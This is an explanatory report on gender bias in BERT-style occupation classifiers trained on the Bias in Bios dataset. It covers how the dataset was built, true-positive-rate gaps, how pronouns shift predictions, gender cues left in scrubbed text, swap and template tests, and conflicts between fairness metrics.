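# Gender and identity bias in BERT-style occupation classifiers, and how its mitigation is evaluated

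## What is an occupation classifier, and when does it count as biased?

An occupation classifier is a program that takes a text about a person and picks that person's occupation from a fixed list. Its usual purpose is to help recruiters find people in a given occupation, such as surgeons, from free-text descriptions on personal websites and staff pages. Such classifiers often recognise women and men in the same occupation at different rates. For example, a classifier may find most of the male surgeons in a collection of biographies but miss many of the female ones, and do the reverse with nurses.

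Most of the evidence on bias in occupation classifiers comes from a single dataset of about 400,000 web biographies, which *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced. The dataset is also called Bias in Bios, or Bios for short. The paper illustrates the task with an invented biography that opens "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." The rest mentions her degree from Lehigh University and her experience with weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. The classifier receives everything except the opening sentence, and the correct answer is *nurse*. The mention of surgery makes the task harder because *surgeon* is also one of the possible answers.

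### From biography to label

A BERT-style occupation classifier has two parts. An encoder turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), also called a representation, and a small classification layer predicts an occupation from that vector. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google.

BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special token called CLS (for "classification") in front of them. Each token starts with its own vector. A stack of layers, twelve in the smaller standard version, then updates every vector using the vectors of all the other tokens. The final vector for "patient" in Nancy Lee's biography therefore depends on "support" beside it and on "She" a sentence earlier. The CLS token doesn't stand for any word in the text, so its final vector of 768 numbers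 can serve as a summary of the whole text.

Training happens in two rounds. The first is pre-training, for which Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, blanked out most of those, and trained the model to guess the originals from the surrounding text. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Neither task needs human labels or involves sorting people into occupations.

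The second round adds the classification layer. For Bios, this layer has 28 rows of 768 weights, one row per occupation, which adds 21,504 weights to the encoder's 110 million. Multiplying the CLS vector by each row gives 28 scores, and the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities. The classifier predicts the occupation with the highest probability.

An engineer can train only the new weights, leaving the encoder *frozen*, or train the encoder as well, which is called *fine-tuning*. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) fed the CLS vector from a frozen BERT into a linear classifier, which was correct for 80.9% of biographies. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) fine-tuned BERT and a close relative, ALBERT, on Bios. A few thousand labelled examples are typically enough for fine-tuning, according to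 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and Bios has more than 250,000.

Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a text until the model is fine-tuned. This seems too strong for occupations, since a classifier using the frozen vector reached 80.9% accuracy. But Ravfogel and colleagues got 78.2% from a model that uses only which words occur, so the frozen BERT vector did not add much.

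With a frozen encoder, any gender information in the vector comes from the pre-training text and the biography, and the labelled data can only affect how the last layer uses that information. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, which makes it hard to separate the labelled data's effect on bias from that of the pre-training text.

BERT is old by the standards of the field, but encoders like it remain the most common choice for classification when speed matters, according to *mmBERT* (2025), which introduces a newer one. *NeoMME* (2026) describes Ettin, a comparison of encoders and text-generating models of matching shape, trained on the same data. The encoders did better at classification, while the text-generating models did better at generation.

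### Building the dataset

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a likely name (two capitalised words) followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's standard list of occupations. An extra word could come before the title, such as "registered" in Nancy Lee's case. They chose the 28 most frequent occupations, merging a few, so that an economics professor counts as a professor. Then they collected matching biographies from sixteen crawls made between 2014 and 2018 and removed duplicates.

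This gave them 397,340 biographies, with a median length of 72 tokens. They used the job title in the first sentence as the label and removed that sentence from the classifier's input. They took gender from the pronouns, since people usually write such biographies in the third person and a "he" or "she" is nearly always available. They split the biographies into a training set (65%, or 258,370), a validation set for tuning (10%, or 39,635) and a test set (25%, or 99,335), dividing each occupation in the same proportions.

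Their classifiers used word occurrences, averaged word vectors, and a recurrent neural network, which is an older design than BERT and processes a text one word after another. The BERT results on Bios come from later work by other people.

The occupations differ greatly in size, from 118,400 professors, almost 30% of the total, to 1,406 rappers. A quarter of the rappers is about 350 people, and only some of those are women, so any rate for female rappers is based on a small group. The professors also distort overall accuracy, since a program that always answered "professor" would be right for almost 30% of the biographies. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 general-purpose language models on Bios without training them for the task, and the smallest scored 13.9%, lower than that program would.

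The labels appear accurate. *MultiContrievers* (2024) checked 20 random biographies by hand and agreed with the dataset's label on all of them. That is a small sample, though, and even if one label in ten were wrong, it would contain no errors about one time in eight.

The size of the Bios dataset varies between papers. Microsoft, where several of the dataset's creators worked, published code for rebuilding it from the web archive, a process that takes about four days on a 64-core machine. By the time Ravfogel and colleagues assembled their copy, 5,557 biographies were no longer available, and they worked with 393,423. Chen and colleagues used the same training, validation and test sets. Another widely used copy, LabHC's *Bias in Bios* on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, is described as the Ravfogel version but contains 396,189 biographies. The differences are around 1%, too small to change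 an average much, but two papers that report results "on Bios" may not have tested on exactly the same biographies.

### True positive rates and equality of opportunity

Because overall accuracy mostly reflects the big occupations, researchers look at each occupation separately. The basic quantity is the true positive rate, or TPR: of the people who really have an occupation, the share whom the classifier assigns to it. Computing it once for women and once for men, and subtracting, gives the TPR gap. For an occupation $y$,

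$$\text{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\ Y = y)$$

$$\text{Gap}_y = \text{TPR}_{\text{women},y} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men},y}$$

where $Y$ is the true occupation, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one and $G$ the person's gender.

Suppose a test set has 200 female surgeons and 800 male surgeons, and the classifier labels 110 of the women and 560 of the men as surgeons. The rates are 55% for women and 70% for men, so the gap (women's rate minus men's) is −15 percentage points. A negative gap means the classifier misses women more often, though some papers subtract in the other order, which flips the sign. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured a gap of about this size for surgeons.

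A gap of zero corresponds to a fairness criterion called equality of opportunity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) formulated it for yes-or-no decisions such as loans. People who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting it, whichever group they belong to. The criterion applies to Bios if we treat each occupation as a separate yes-or-no question, so that women and men who are surgeons should have the same chance of being classified as surgeons.

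Demographic parity would require the classifier to apply the label "surgeon" to equal shares of women and men. A classifier that made no mistakes would fail this test on Bios, because women are only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but 46% of the dataset. A perfect classifier always satisfies equality of opportunity, because its TPR is 100% for both groups. Equality of opportunity takes the make-up of each profession as given and measures only whether the classifier recognises the women and men already in it equally well.

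A classifier can also satisfy this criterion and still be useless. A program that answers "professor" every time has a TPR of 100% for both genders in that occupation and zero for both in the other 27, so it has no gap. Hardt and colleagues point out that constant predictions pass even their stricter criterion, equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. A small gap therefore means little until one knows how accurate the classifier is.

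The TPR gap also does not show what causes it. Hardt and colleagues call measures like theirs "oblivious" because they depend only on the true labels, the predictions and the group, not on the text. The −15-point gap for surgeons could arise because the classifier reacts to the word "she", or because the female surgeons in the data have different specialisms from the men, a possibility that De-Arteaga and colleagues raise. Chen and colleagues pair the TPR gap with a test that swaps the gendered words in a biography and checks whether the prediction changes, which gets closer to identifying the cause. But when a paper on Bios calls a classifier biased, it usually means that the TPR gaps are not zero, whatever their cause.

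### What a missed surgeon loses

The TPR gap treats recognition in one's own occupation as a benefit, but whether it is one depends on how the prediction is used. De-Arteaga and colleagues have recruiters in mind, who often go through candidates' websites by hand to work out what each person does. A classifier could do this for them. If a recruiter then searches for surgeons by predicted occupation, a surgeon labelled *nurse* will be missing from the results, rather than just ranked lower.

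Large recruiting platforms have a step where this could happen. By LinkedIn's count, 5.7 million recruiting professionals use its recruiting product. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2026) describes how the product's search works, as far as published documents show. A first stage retrieves a pool of candidates by matching features of their profiles, such as job titles and skills. A second stage scores and ranks only the people in that pool. LinkedIn has also described a correction that keeps the share of women near the top of the ranking close to their share of the pool. The correction cannot help a woman whom the first stage missed, because it compares the ranking only with the pool.

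None of this shows that LinkedIn runs a BERT classifier over biographies, and LinkedIn doesn't need to guess members' job titles if they have filled them in. The missed surgeon is a plausible scenario, but nobody has observed it on Bios, which contains no recruiters, searches or job offers.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) provides terms for this distinction. An *allocational* harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as jobs, unfairly between social groups. A *representational* harm occurs when a system portrays a group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to acknowledge that it exists. A female surgeon labelled *nurse* may suffer both. She won't appear when a recruiter searches for surgeons, and the label repeats an old stereotype about women in hospitals, which would be objectionable even if no recruiter ever searched.

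Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 16% conflated allocational and representational harm in their motivations. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Their scheme counts differences in how well a system performs for different groups as representational harm. By that standard, a TPR gap on Bios becomes an allocational harm only when somebody uses the predictions to decide who gets seen. De-Arteaga and colleagues are careful to call allocation harms "potential".

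### Limits of the dataset

Bios labels each person as one of two genders, based on the pronouns in their biography. Its creators acknowledge that this erases people who do not fit either category. The biographies are all in English. They have no labels for race or class, so the standard dataset cannot show whether, for example, Black female surgeons fare worse than white female surgeons.

The search pattern also affects who is in the dataset. It excludes a surgeon whose page opens with "Dr Lee specialises in", and probably a rapper with a one-word stage name. We also can't be sure whether the subject or someone else, such as a publicist, wrote a given biography, which matters when explaining why the texts about women and men differ.

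The people in Bios are also not a representative sample of the workforce. Professors make up 30% of them, a higher share than in any labour market. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the demographics differ but think this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems right for the finding that gaps exist and tend to follow each occupation's gender balance. It is less convincing for the size of any particular gap, which depends on who is in the data and which other occupations are on the list. For example, a classifier is more likely to miss surgeons when it can confuse them with nurses and physicians, and a recruiter's database would have a different mix of people and occupations. A gap of −15 points on Bios is evidence that a classifier can treat female surgeons worse, but it is a poor estimate of how much worse the classifier would treat them in a hospital's applicant pool.

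## How does a word like "nurse" become tied to gender inside a classifier?

Engineers train an occupation classifier to give the correct occupation a high probability. Gender helps with that on Bios, so the classifier can learn to use it without being instructed to. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) counts 17,236 women and 1,735 men among the dataset's nurses, against 1,972 women and 11,301 men among its surgeons. A biography with "she" is therefore much more likely to belong to a nurse than one with "he", and a classifier that uses this fact will make fewer mistakes.

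### What a pronoun does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Split a biography into a pronoun and the remaining text $x$, and suppose that within each occupation the two are independent. In other words, female surgeons' biographies differ from male surgeons' only in the pronoun. Then the odds of nurse against surgeon (the ratio of the two probabilities) are

$$\frac{P(\text{nurse}\mid x,\text{she})}{P(\text{surgeon}\mid x,\text{she})}=\frac{P(\text{nurse}\mid x)}{P(\text{surgeon}\mid x)}\times\frac{P(\text{she}\mid\text{nurse})}{P(\text{she}\mid\text{surgeon})}$$

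About 90% of the nurses in Bios are women, as are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. Dividing the first share by the second gives 0.90/0.146, so "she" multiplies the odds of nurse over surgeon by about 6.2. "He" multiplies them by 0.10/0.854, or about 0.12.

If the rest of a biography favours surgeon over nurse by 3 to 1, adding "he" raises the probability of surgeon (counting only these two occupations) from 75% to about 96%. Adding "she" instead lowers it to 33%, so the classifier predicts "nurse".

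In logarithms, "she" adds 1.8 to the log-odds of nurse over surgeon and "he" subtracts 2.1. A linear classification layer can represent this easily, because it computes log-odds by adding things up. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the CLS vector and $\mathbf{w}$ an occupation's row of weights, then, leaving out a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{nurse})}{P(\text{surgeon})}=(\mathbf{w}_{\text{nurse}}-\mathbf{w}_{\text{surgeon}})\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

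Replacing "he" with "she" changes $\mathbf{h}$. If the change points partly along the difference between the two rows, the odds move towards nurse. Training ties the label "nurse" to gender by adjusting the weights until such shifts in the odds roughly match how strongly gendered words are associated with the occupation in the training data.

This is good statistics, as an example with 400 people shows. Ignoring the pronoun, each person's biography favours surgeon over nurse by 3 to 1, so on the assumptions above, 300 of them are surgeons and 100 are nurses.

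| Group | People | Correct without the pronoun | Correct with the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Male surgeons | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Female nurses | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Male nurses | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 346 |

Using the pronoun raises accuracy from 75% to 86.5%, but it cuts the TPR for female surgeons in this group from 100% to zero, while the TPR for male surgeons stays at 100%. Training for accuracy favours using the pronoun because the classifier then gets 90 more female nurses right and only 44 more female surgeons wrong. The pronoun can also cause male nurses to be classified as surgeons. If the rest of the text favours nurse 3 to 1, "he" lowers the probability of nurse to 26%.

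The classifier labels a woman a surgeon only if her text favours surgeon over nurse by more than 6.2 to 1, but it can label a man a surgeon even when his text favours *nurse* 8 to 1. The pronoun matters much less when the text is clear. At 100 to 1 for surgeon, the classifier still gives a woman a 94% probability of being a surgeon, so the bias harms women whose biographies are ambiguous.

Pronouns are also stronger evidence of occupation in Bios than outside it. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), a study of name-based bias in job recommendations, reproduces US labour statistics for 2023, in which women were 87.4% of registered nurses and 20.0% of surgeons. With those shares, "she" would multiply the odds of nurse over surgeon by 4.4 rather than 6.2. The woman in the 3-to-1 example would have a 41% chance of being a surgeon, and the most accurate guess would still be "nurse".

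### Tests on trained classifiers

Real classifiers show this pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped other explicit gender indicators, such as "she" and "he". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the classifier based on word occurrences, 12.2% with averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the recurrent network. They then examined the people whom the word-occurrence classifier labelled correctly only after the swap. Among women, the occupation pairs with the largest shares of such errors included rappers mislabelled as models and surgeons mislabelled as professors or physicians. Among men, they included paralegals mislabelled as attorneys. In each case, the person's gender made up a larger share of the wrongly predicted occupation than of the correct one.

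Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for a BERT-style model in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT with more pre-training, on 27 of the 28 occupations and reached 87.5% accuracy. They then masked every name and pronoun and measured how the predicted occupation's share of the probability changed against each alternative, counting only those two occupations. For biographies that the model had labelled *nurse*, masking lowered the share of *nurse* by an average of 3.5 percentage points against *physician* and 1.8 against *surgeon*, but by less than 0.1 against *paralegal*. The biggest effect they report is 10.5 points, for *paralegal* against *attorney*. Names and pronouns affect the prediction most when the two occupations have similar vocabulary but different gender shares, as expected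 from the odds calculation.

These averages are small partly because they include all the biographies whose occupation is clear. They may also include some effects of ethnicity, since names can indicate that too. But when Jacovi and colleagues erased linear gender information from the vectors instead of masking words, the largest effect was again on the choice between *paralegal* and *attorney*.

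First names alone can have this effect, even in models not trained on the Bios labels. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports a test in which large language models predicted occupations from 270 biographies per occupation, half of them about women. The researchers inserted each name into the same biographies, so any difference in results between names must have come from the names themselves. True positive rates were higher when the gender people associate with the name matched the occupation's gender stereotype.

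The odds calculation also implies that if women were half of every occupation in the training data, "she" would multiply the odds by 0.5/0.5, or 1, and so have no effect. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) gradually resampled the training set towards equal occupation sizes and equal gender shares, and the gaps of an otherwise untreated classifier shrank. When they continued past equality, so that majorities became minorities, the gaps grew again.

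### What remains in scrubbed text

The calculation assumed that women's and men's biographies within an occupation differ only in the pronoun. If so, scrubbing would remove all the gender information and close every gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues scrubbed the biographies by deleting the subject's first name and eleven words, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", then checked whether a classifier could still predict gender.

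A classifier that recognises a biography as a nurse's can predict "woman" and usually be right. The gender classifiers were therefore trained on 42,000 biographies, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations. Knowing the occupation doesn't help with such data, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words occur, reached 65.5%, and a recurrent network reached 68.2%.

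The description of this sample can't be exactly right. Only 15 occupations have 1,000 biographies of each gender in Han and colleagues' counts for a slightly smaller copy of the training set. Some of the 21 occupations probably contributed fewer people, or the same people more than once. This doesn't undermine the main result, because the test biographies came from a separate part of the dataset.

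In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, to predict gender from Bios and got 99% accuracy on the full biographies. After they replaced first names with "Sam" and used a dictionary to replace other explicit gender indicators, accuracy was still 90%. Occupation alone would give about 62%, so most of the remaining signal must come from something else in the text.

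The rise from 68% to 90% may not be due only to the modern encoder, because the two tests differ in other ways. Jourdan and colleagues had several times as much training data and did not balance it by occupation, so their model could combine clues about the occupation with clues about the person. Both results show that deleting names and pronouns leaves a lot of gender information behind.

Some of that information is in obvious words. De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent network represents a biography as a weighted average of vectors, one per word, and the attention weights indicate how much each word contributes. When they added up the weights that the gender classifier gave to each word, "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently had the highest totals. These words are proxies, meaning that they are not on the list of explicit indicators but carry some of the same information.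 Deleting every proxy isn't practical, because many ordinary words correlate with gender to some degree.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then tested whether the *occupation* classifier relies on these proxies by comparing a version trained on the full text with one trained on scrubbed text. The classifier trained on scrubbed text gave more attention to the word "women" in every occupation, with a smaller shift for "wife" and "husband". When given biographies that still contained "she", it also put more weight on that word than the classifier that had seen "she" in training. They attribute this to the pre-trained word vectors, which let a classifier respond to words missing from its own training data.

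Attention weights are weak evidence of cause. A weight shows how much of a word's vector enters the average, but not whether the word changes the prediction. The weights in a biography also have to sum to one, so removing "she" and "her" shifts their weight to other words, and "women" may receive some of it for that reason alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that "women" received attention even in occupations with little or no gap. A better test would be to delete "women" and count the predictions that change, as Jacovi and colleagues did with names and pronouns.

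The word "women" in a biography may describe the subject, as in "one of the first women to lead the department", or the subject's patients, as in "women's health". The second use relates to the person's work, which again raises the possibility that female surgeons have different specialisms from male surgeons. If the women's specialisms share more vocabulary with those of physicians, a classifier could miss female surgeons more often without using gender. The 65.5% and 68.2% figures can't distinguish the effect of specialism from the effect of gender, because a specialism that is more common among women also helps to predict gender.

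### Where gender sits in the vectors

An encoder turns all this text into 768 numbers. Jourdan and colleagues examined whether gender and occupation are separated within these numbers in a RoBERTa model trained to predict occupations. They broke the model's final vectors down into 20 components using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. Then they altered each component and measured how much the predictions of gender and occupation changed.

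One component had an importance of 32% for gender and 5% for occupation, and it responded to words such as "he" and "she". Another had 12% for gender and 33% for occupation, and seemed to be about professors, who are fairly evenly split between women and men. A third had 16% for gender and 12% for occupation, and drew on biographies from occupations with a skewed gender balance, such as dietitian and software engineer. Components like the third are troublesome because removing them would remove information about occupation as well as gender.

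The separation was less clear in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where the component that mattered most for occupation in the comparison also had an importance of 17% for gender. With a different decomposition, the components had no interpretable meaning. So gender and occupation share parts of the representation, but whether those parts can be clearly labeled depends on the decomposition used.

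These models had already finished pre-training. To see gender information appear, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and saved copies during training. They trained it on 508 books containing about 26 million words, less than 1% of what the original BERT had.

At each stage they collected the in-context vectors of clearly gendered words, such as *koning* (king) and *koningin* (queen), and fitted a linear classifier to separate female from male. They kept all occurrences of a word on the same side of the split between training and test data, so memorising particular words wouldn't help. Accuracy began near 50% and passed 68% by the end of the second epoch (each epoch is a full pass through the books). It levelled off just above 92% after about epoch 20. The model's error at guessing hidden words dropped suddenly between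 epochs 16 and 20, which suggests that gender became separable as the model got better at Dutch in general.

The information about gender was spread over multiple dimensions of the vector. The best of the 768 dimensions, used alone, separated the words with more than 77% accuracy, but leaving it out hardly affected the result. Klein and colleagues also report that many individual dimensions identify male words well, but only a few identify female words well. They interpret this as a male default, but this result is less convincing than the first because a poor classifier that labels nearly every word male would produce the same pattern.

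They then tested whether an explicit gender cue could overcome a stereotype. They built 5,148 short sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"), took the vector of the profession word, and checked which side of the gender boundary it fell on. They counted a profession as stereotypically female if women held more than half of its jobs in Dutch labour statistics. The vector fell on the side matching the subject's gender in 82.5% of sentences where that gender fitted the stereotype, but in only 43.7% of sentences where it didn't, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

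The form of the profession word made a large difference. Dutch has feminine forms for many jobs, such as *verpleegster* beside *verpleger* for a nurse. When the sentence had a female subject and a stereotypically male job, the vector fell on the female side 83% of the time with the feminine form, but only 9% with the unmarked form. Starting the sentence with "she" or "the woman" therefore did very little to move an unmarked, stereotypically male profession to the female side.

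Part of this may come from the measurement. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their gender direction may mix word endings with social stereotypes, which would favour the feminine forms. Their test formula also uses only the sign of the projection onto that direction and omits the constant the linear classifier learned. If that constant was not close to zero, omitting it would shift every profession towards the same gender. This could exaggerate a male default, but it wouldn't easily explain why men in stereotypically female jobs scored only 40%, against 93% for men in stereotypically male ones.

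Pronouns may still influence an English occupation classifier. Klein and colleagues studied the vector of one word in a short Dutch sentence, and they did not train a classifier to predict occupations. A Bios classifier uses a vector for the whole biography, and Jourdan and colleagues used RoBERTa to predict the subject's gender from the full text with 99% accuracy. The Dutch result suggests that a female surgeon's pronoun may make the classifier less likely to label her a surgeon, while the vectors of male-associated words elsewhere in her biography stay much as they would be for a man.

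Those other words matter on Bios because the classifier never receives the opening sentence with the job title. In *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, Sabir and Sharma (2025) studied verbs and objects as well as occupations, using sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by him/her". BERT preferred "him" in 67% of them. The figure was 72% for GPT-4o and 48% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so newer models did not consistently lean less towards men.

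To estimate what each word contributes, Sabir and Sharma started from the probability that GPT-2, an older text-generating model, gives to each pronoun, and raised it according to how similar the pronoun's word vector is to that of the verb, the object or the occupation. They conclude that objects lean female and verbs lean male. On these sentences, objects lean female with all five sets of word vectors they tried, but verbs lean male with only three, one of them by 51% to 49%. On two older collections of test sentences, the male lean of verbs was much stronger, at 81% or more.

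Replacing the occupation with "someone" cut GPT-2's preference for "him" from 51% to 40%, so some of the gender association came from the rest of the sentence. This fits with the gender information that remains in scrubbed biographies. But the word-by-word scores come from GPT-2 and separate word vectors, so they don't measure how far a verb such as "crafted" would shift a BERT classifier's prediction on Bios.

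## How is disparity measured for each occupation, and how are 28 gaps summarised?

The most direct way to measure disparity is to run a classifier on real biographies with known occupations and compare its results for women and men in each occupation. This captures every difference between women's and men's biographies that affects the prediction, including proxies such as "husband". But it can't separate the effect of gender from the effects of other differences, such as specialism.

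Some researchers first balance the test set so that each occupation has as many women as men. They discard biographies from the larger group (subsampling) or repeat biographies from the smaller one (oversampling). Balancing barely changes some measures of bias but reverses others. Researchers can also swap the gendered words in real biographies or write their own short test sentences.

### Swapping the gendered words

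De-Arteaga and colleagues compare their swap test to an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés that differed only in the names. In the swap test, between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier.

The original biographies included first names but the swapped ones did not, so some predictions may have changed because of the missing name rather than the changed gender. The breakdown of errors supposedly covers the female surgeons whom the bag-of-words classifier labelled correctly only after the swap. Before the swap, 4.8% of them had reportedly been labelled professors, 3.8% physicians, and no more than 3.8% any other single occupation. The remaining 91% would then have to be spread almost evenly over 25 occupations, including DJ and poet, which is hard to believe. The percentages probably refer to a larger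 group, such as all female surgeons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues say that their swap test shows what the classifier would predict if a biography used the other gender's words. To find out what it would predict if the *person* had the other gender, one would also have to change everything else that correlates with gender. If Nancy Lee were a man, he might have trained in a different specialism or described the same work differently. Some swaps also change more than gender. "Her husband" becomes "his husband", which is much rarer in the training data and adds new information about the person.

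Counting changed predictions also misses shifts too small to change the top occupation. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, measure the size of the shift by comparing the log-odds of a label for two edited versions of a text. Under their assumptions, the difference depends only on how common each gender is under each label. With the Bios figures for nurse against surgeon, the "she" and "he" versions would differ by about 4, whatever else the biography contains.

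This calculation assumes that an edit changes only the gender, and that the rest of the text is unrelated to gender once the occupation is known. The second assumption is false for Bios, since classifiers can predict gender from scrubbed biographies. The shift still measures the effect of the edited words, but it leaves out the effect of gender proxies in the rest of the text.

Chen and colleagues turned the swap into a gap for each occupation, which can be compared with the ordinary TPR gap. They made a female and a male version of every biography in an occupation and calculated

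$$\text{SwapGap}_y = P(\hat{Y}_{\text{she}} = y \mid Y = y) - P(\hat{Y}_{\text{he}} = y \mid Y = y)$$

where $\hat{Y}_{\text{she}}$ and $\hat{Y}_{\text{he}}$ are the predictions for the two versions. The same people appear in both terms, so differences in specialism cancel out.

Averaged over the 28 occupations as a root mean square, BERT's ordinary gaps were 7.5 percentage points and its swap gaps were 1.5. These figures aren't comparable with those from most other work on Bios, because Chen and colleagues kept the first sentence of each biography and blanked out only the job title. This made the task much easier, and BERT was right 95.6% of the time. They also swapped gendered pronouns and titles but not first names, so "Nancy" could stay in a biography about "him", which probably makes the swap gaps smaller.

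They also tested the two measures on a bag-of-words classifier, where they could set the weights of the gendered words by hand. With those weights at zero, the swap gap was necessarily zero for every occupation, but the ordinary gap remained for most. A classifier can therefore have no swap gap and still recognise women and men at different rates.

The two measures can differ on which gender is worse off, as they did for seven occupations in the unmodified bag-of-words classifier. Female pastors had a TPR 1.3 points higher than male pastors, but the female version of a pastor's biography was 8.8 points less likely to get the right label than the male version. Something else in the female pastors' biographies must have offset the effect of the pronouns. For physicians, the ordinary gap was +10.5 points and the swap gap was −0.5. Someone checking whether a search will find female physicians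 needs the ordinary gap, while the swap gap shows whether the classifier reacts to "she".

### Template sentences

In a template test, researchers write the sentences themselves, so they know that the correct answer doesn't depend on gender. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known example, Winogender. It tests coreference resolution, which means working out who a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic. The paired sentence ends with "she was already dead", so "she" is the passenger.

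The test by Rudinger and colleagues covers 60 occupations, with two sentence templates for each. Each template is used with "she", "he" and "they", and with either a specific second person (such as "the passenger") or just "someone", which makes 720 sentences. People recruited online identified whom the pronoun was meant to refer to 94.9% of the time. The three programs tested gave different answers for the male and female versions of a sentence 68%, 28% and 13% of the time. None linked "she" to a manager in any sentence, although 38.5% of US managers were women.

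*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents WinoBias, a test in which each sentence mentions two of 40 occupations. Half of the test requires linking a pronoun to an occupation that fits the gender stereotype, and the other half to one that doesn't. The difference in accuracy between the halves measures bias.

The results depend heavily on how the test sentences are worded. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, added clauses and adjectives to the Winogender sentences, or replaced words with synonyms, without changing who the pronoun referred to. On the original sentences, a model based on SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. After they added a harmless clause about the second person in the sentence, such as "who just returned from the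 beach", the SpanBERT model looked like the more biased of the two.

Rudinger and colleagues warned that their test can reveal bias in a system but can't prove that there is none. The test is even weaker evidence about occupation classifiers, because its sentences are short, contain the job title and involve a different task. A model that links "he" to "the surgeon" too readily may well miss female surgeons in Bios, but confirming that requires a test on biographies.

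### Four rates from one table

The TPR considers only people who really have the occupation. Three other rates bring in the people who don't, or the label that the classifier gave. For gender $g$ and occupation $y$,

$$\text{FPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\ Y \neq y)$$

$$\text{Precision}_{g,y} = P(Y = y \mid G = g,\ \hat{Y} = y)$$

$$\text{Selection}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g)$$

The false positive rate (FPR) for surgeons is the share of non-surgeons whom the classifier calls surgeons. Precision is the share of predicted surgeons who are surgeons. The selection rate is the share of all people whom the classifier calls surgeons. As with the TPR, each gap is the value for women minus the value for men.

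Here is an invented test set of 500 women and 500 men, all of them surgeons or nurses.

| Group | People | Labelled surgeon | Labelled nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Male surgeons | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| Female nurses | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| Male nurses | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Suppose an engineer tries to close the TPR gap by making the classifier more likely to label women as surgeons. It then labels 80 of the 100 female surgeons as surgeons, but also 80 of the 400 female nurses. Its predictions for men don't change.

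| Rate for *surgeon* | Men | Women before | Gap before | Women after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80% | 60% | −20 | 80% | 0 |
| FPR | 20% | 5% | −15 | 20% | 0 |
| Precision | 94% | 75% | −19 | 50% | −44 |
| Selection rate | 68% | 16% | −52 | 32% | −36 |

The TPR gap is gone, but precision for women has dropped from 75% to 50%. The classifier found 20 more female surgeons and mislabelled 60 more nurses to do it. This follows from how precision depends on the other two rates. If $\pi_g$ is the share of surgeons among people of gender $g$,

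$$\text{Precision}_g = \frac{\pi_g\,\text{TPR}_g}{\pi_g\,\text{TPR}_g + (1-\pi_g)\,\text{FPR}_g}$$

After the change, women and men have the same TPR and the same FPR, and only $\pi$ differs. It is 0.2 for women and 0.8 for men, because most of the women here are nurses. Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved general versions of this conflict, which Chen and colleagues summarise. For a yes-or-no decision, several common measures can't all be equal across groups if the groups differ in how often the true answer is yes. (A classifier that makes no mistakes is an exception for TPR, FPR and precision.)

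So someone has to decide which errors matter more. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, suggest that a program for filtering CVs could tolerate FPR gaps more easily than TPR gaps, because TPR gaps leave out qualified people. That seems right for a recruiter who checks every result, but it is less clear for one who doesn't. If half of the women in a list of surgeons are actually nurses, a recruiter in a hurry may start skipping the women.

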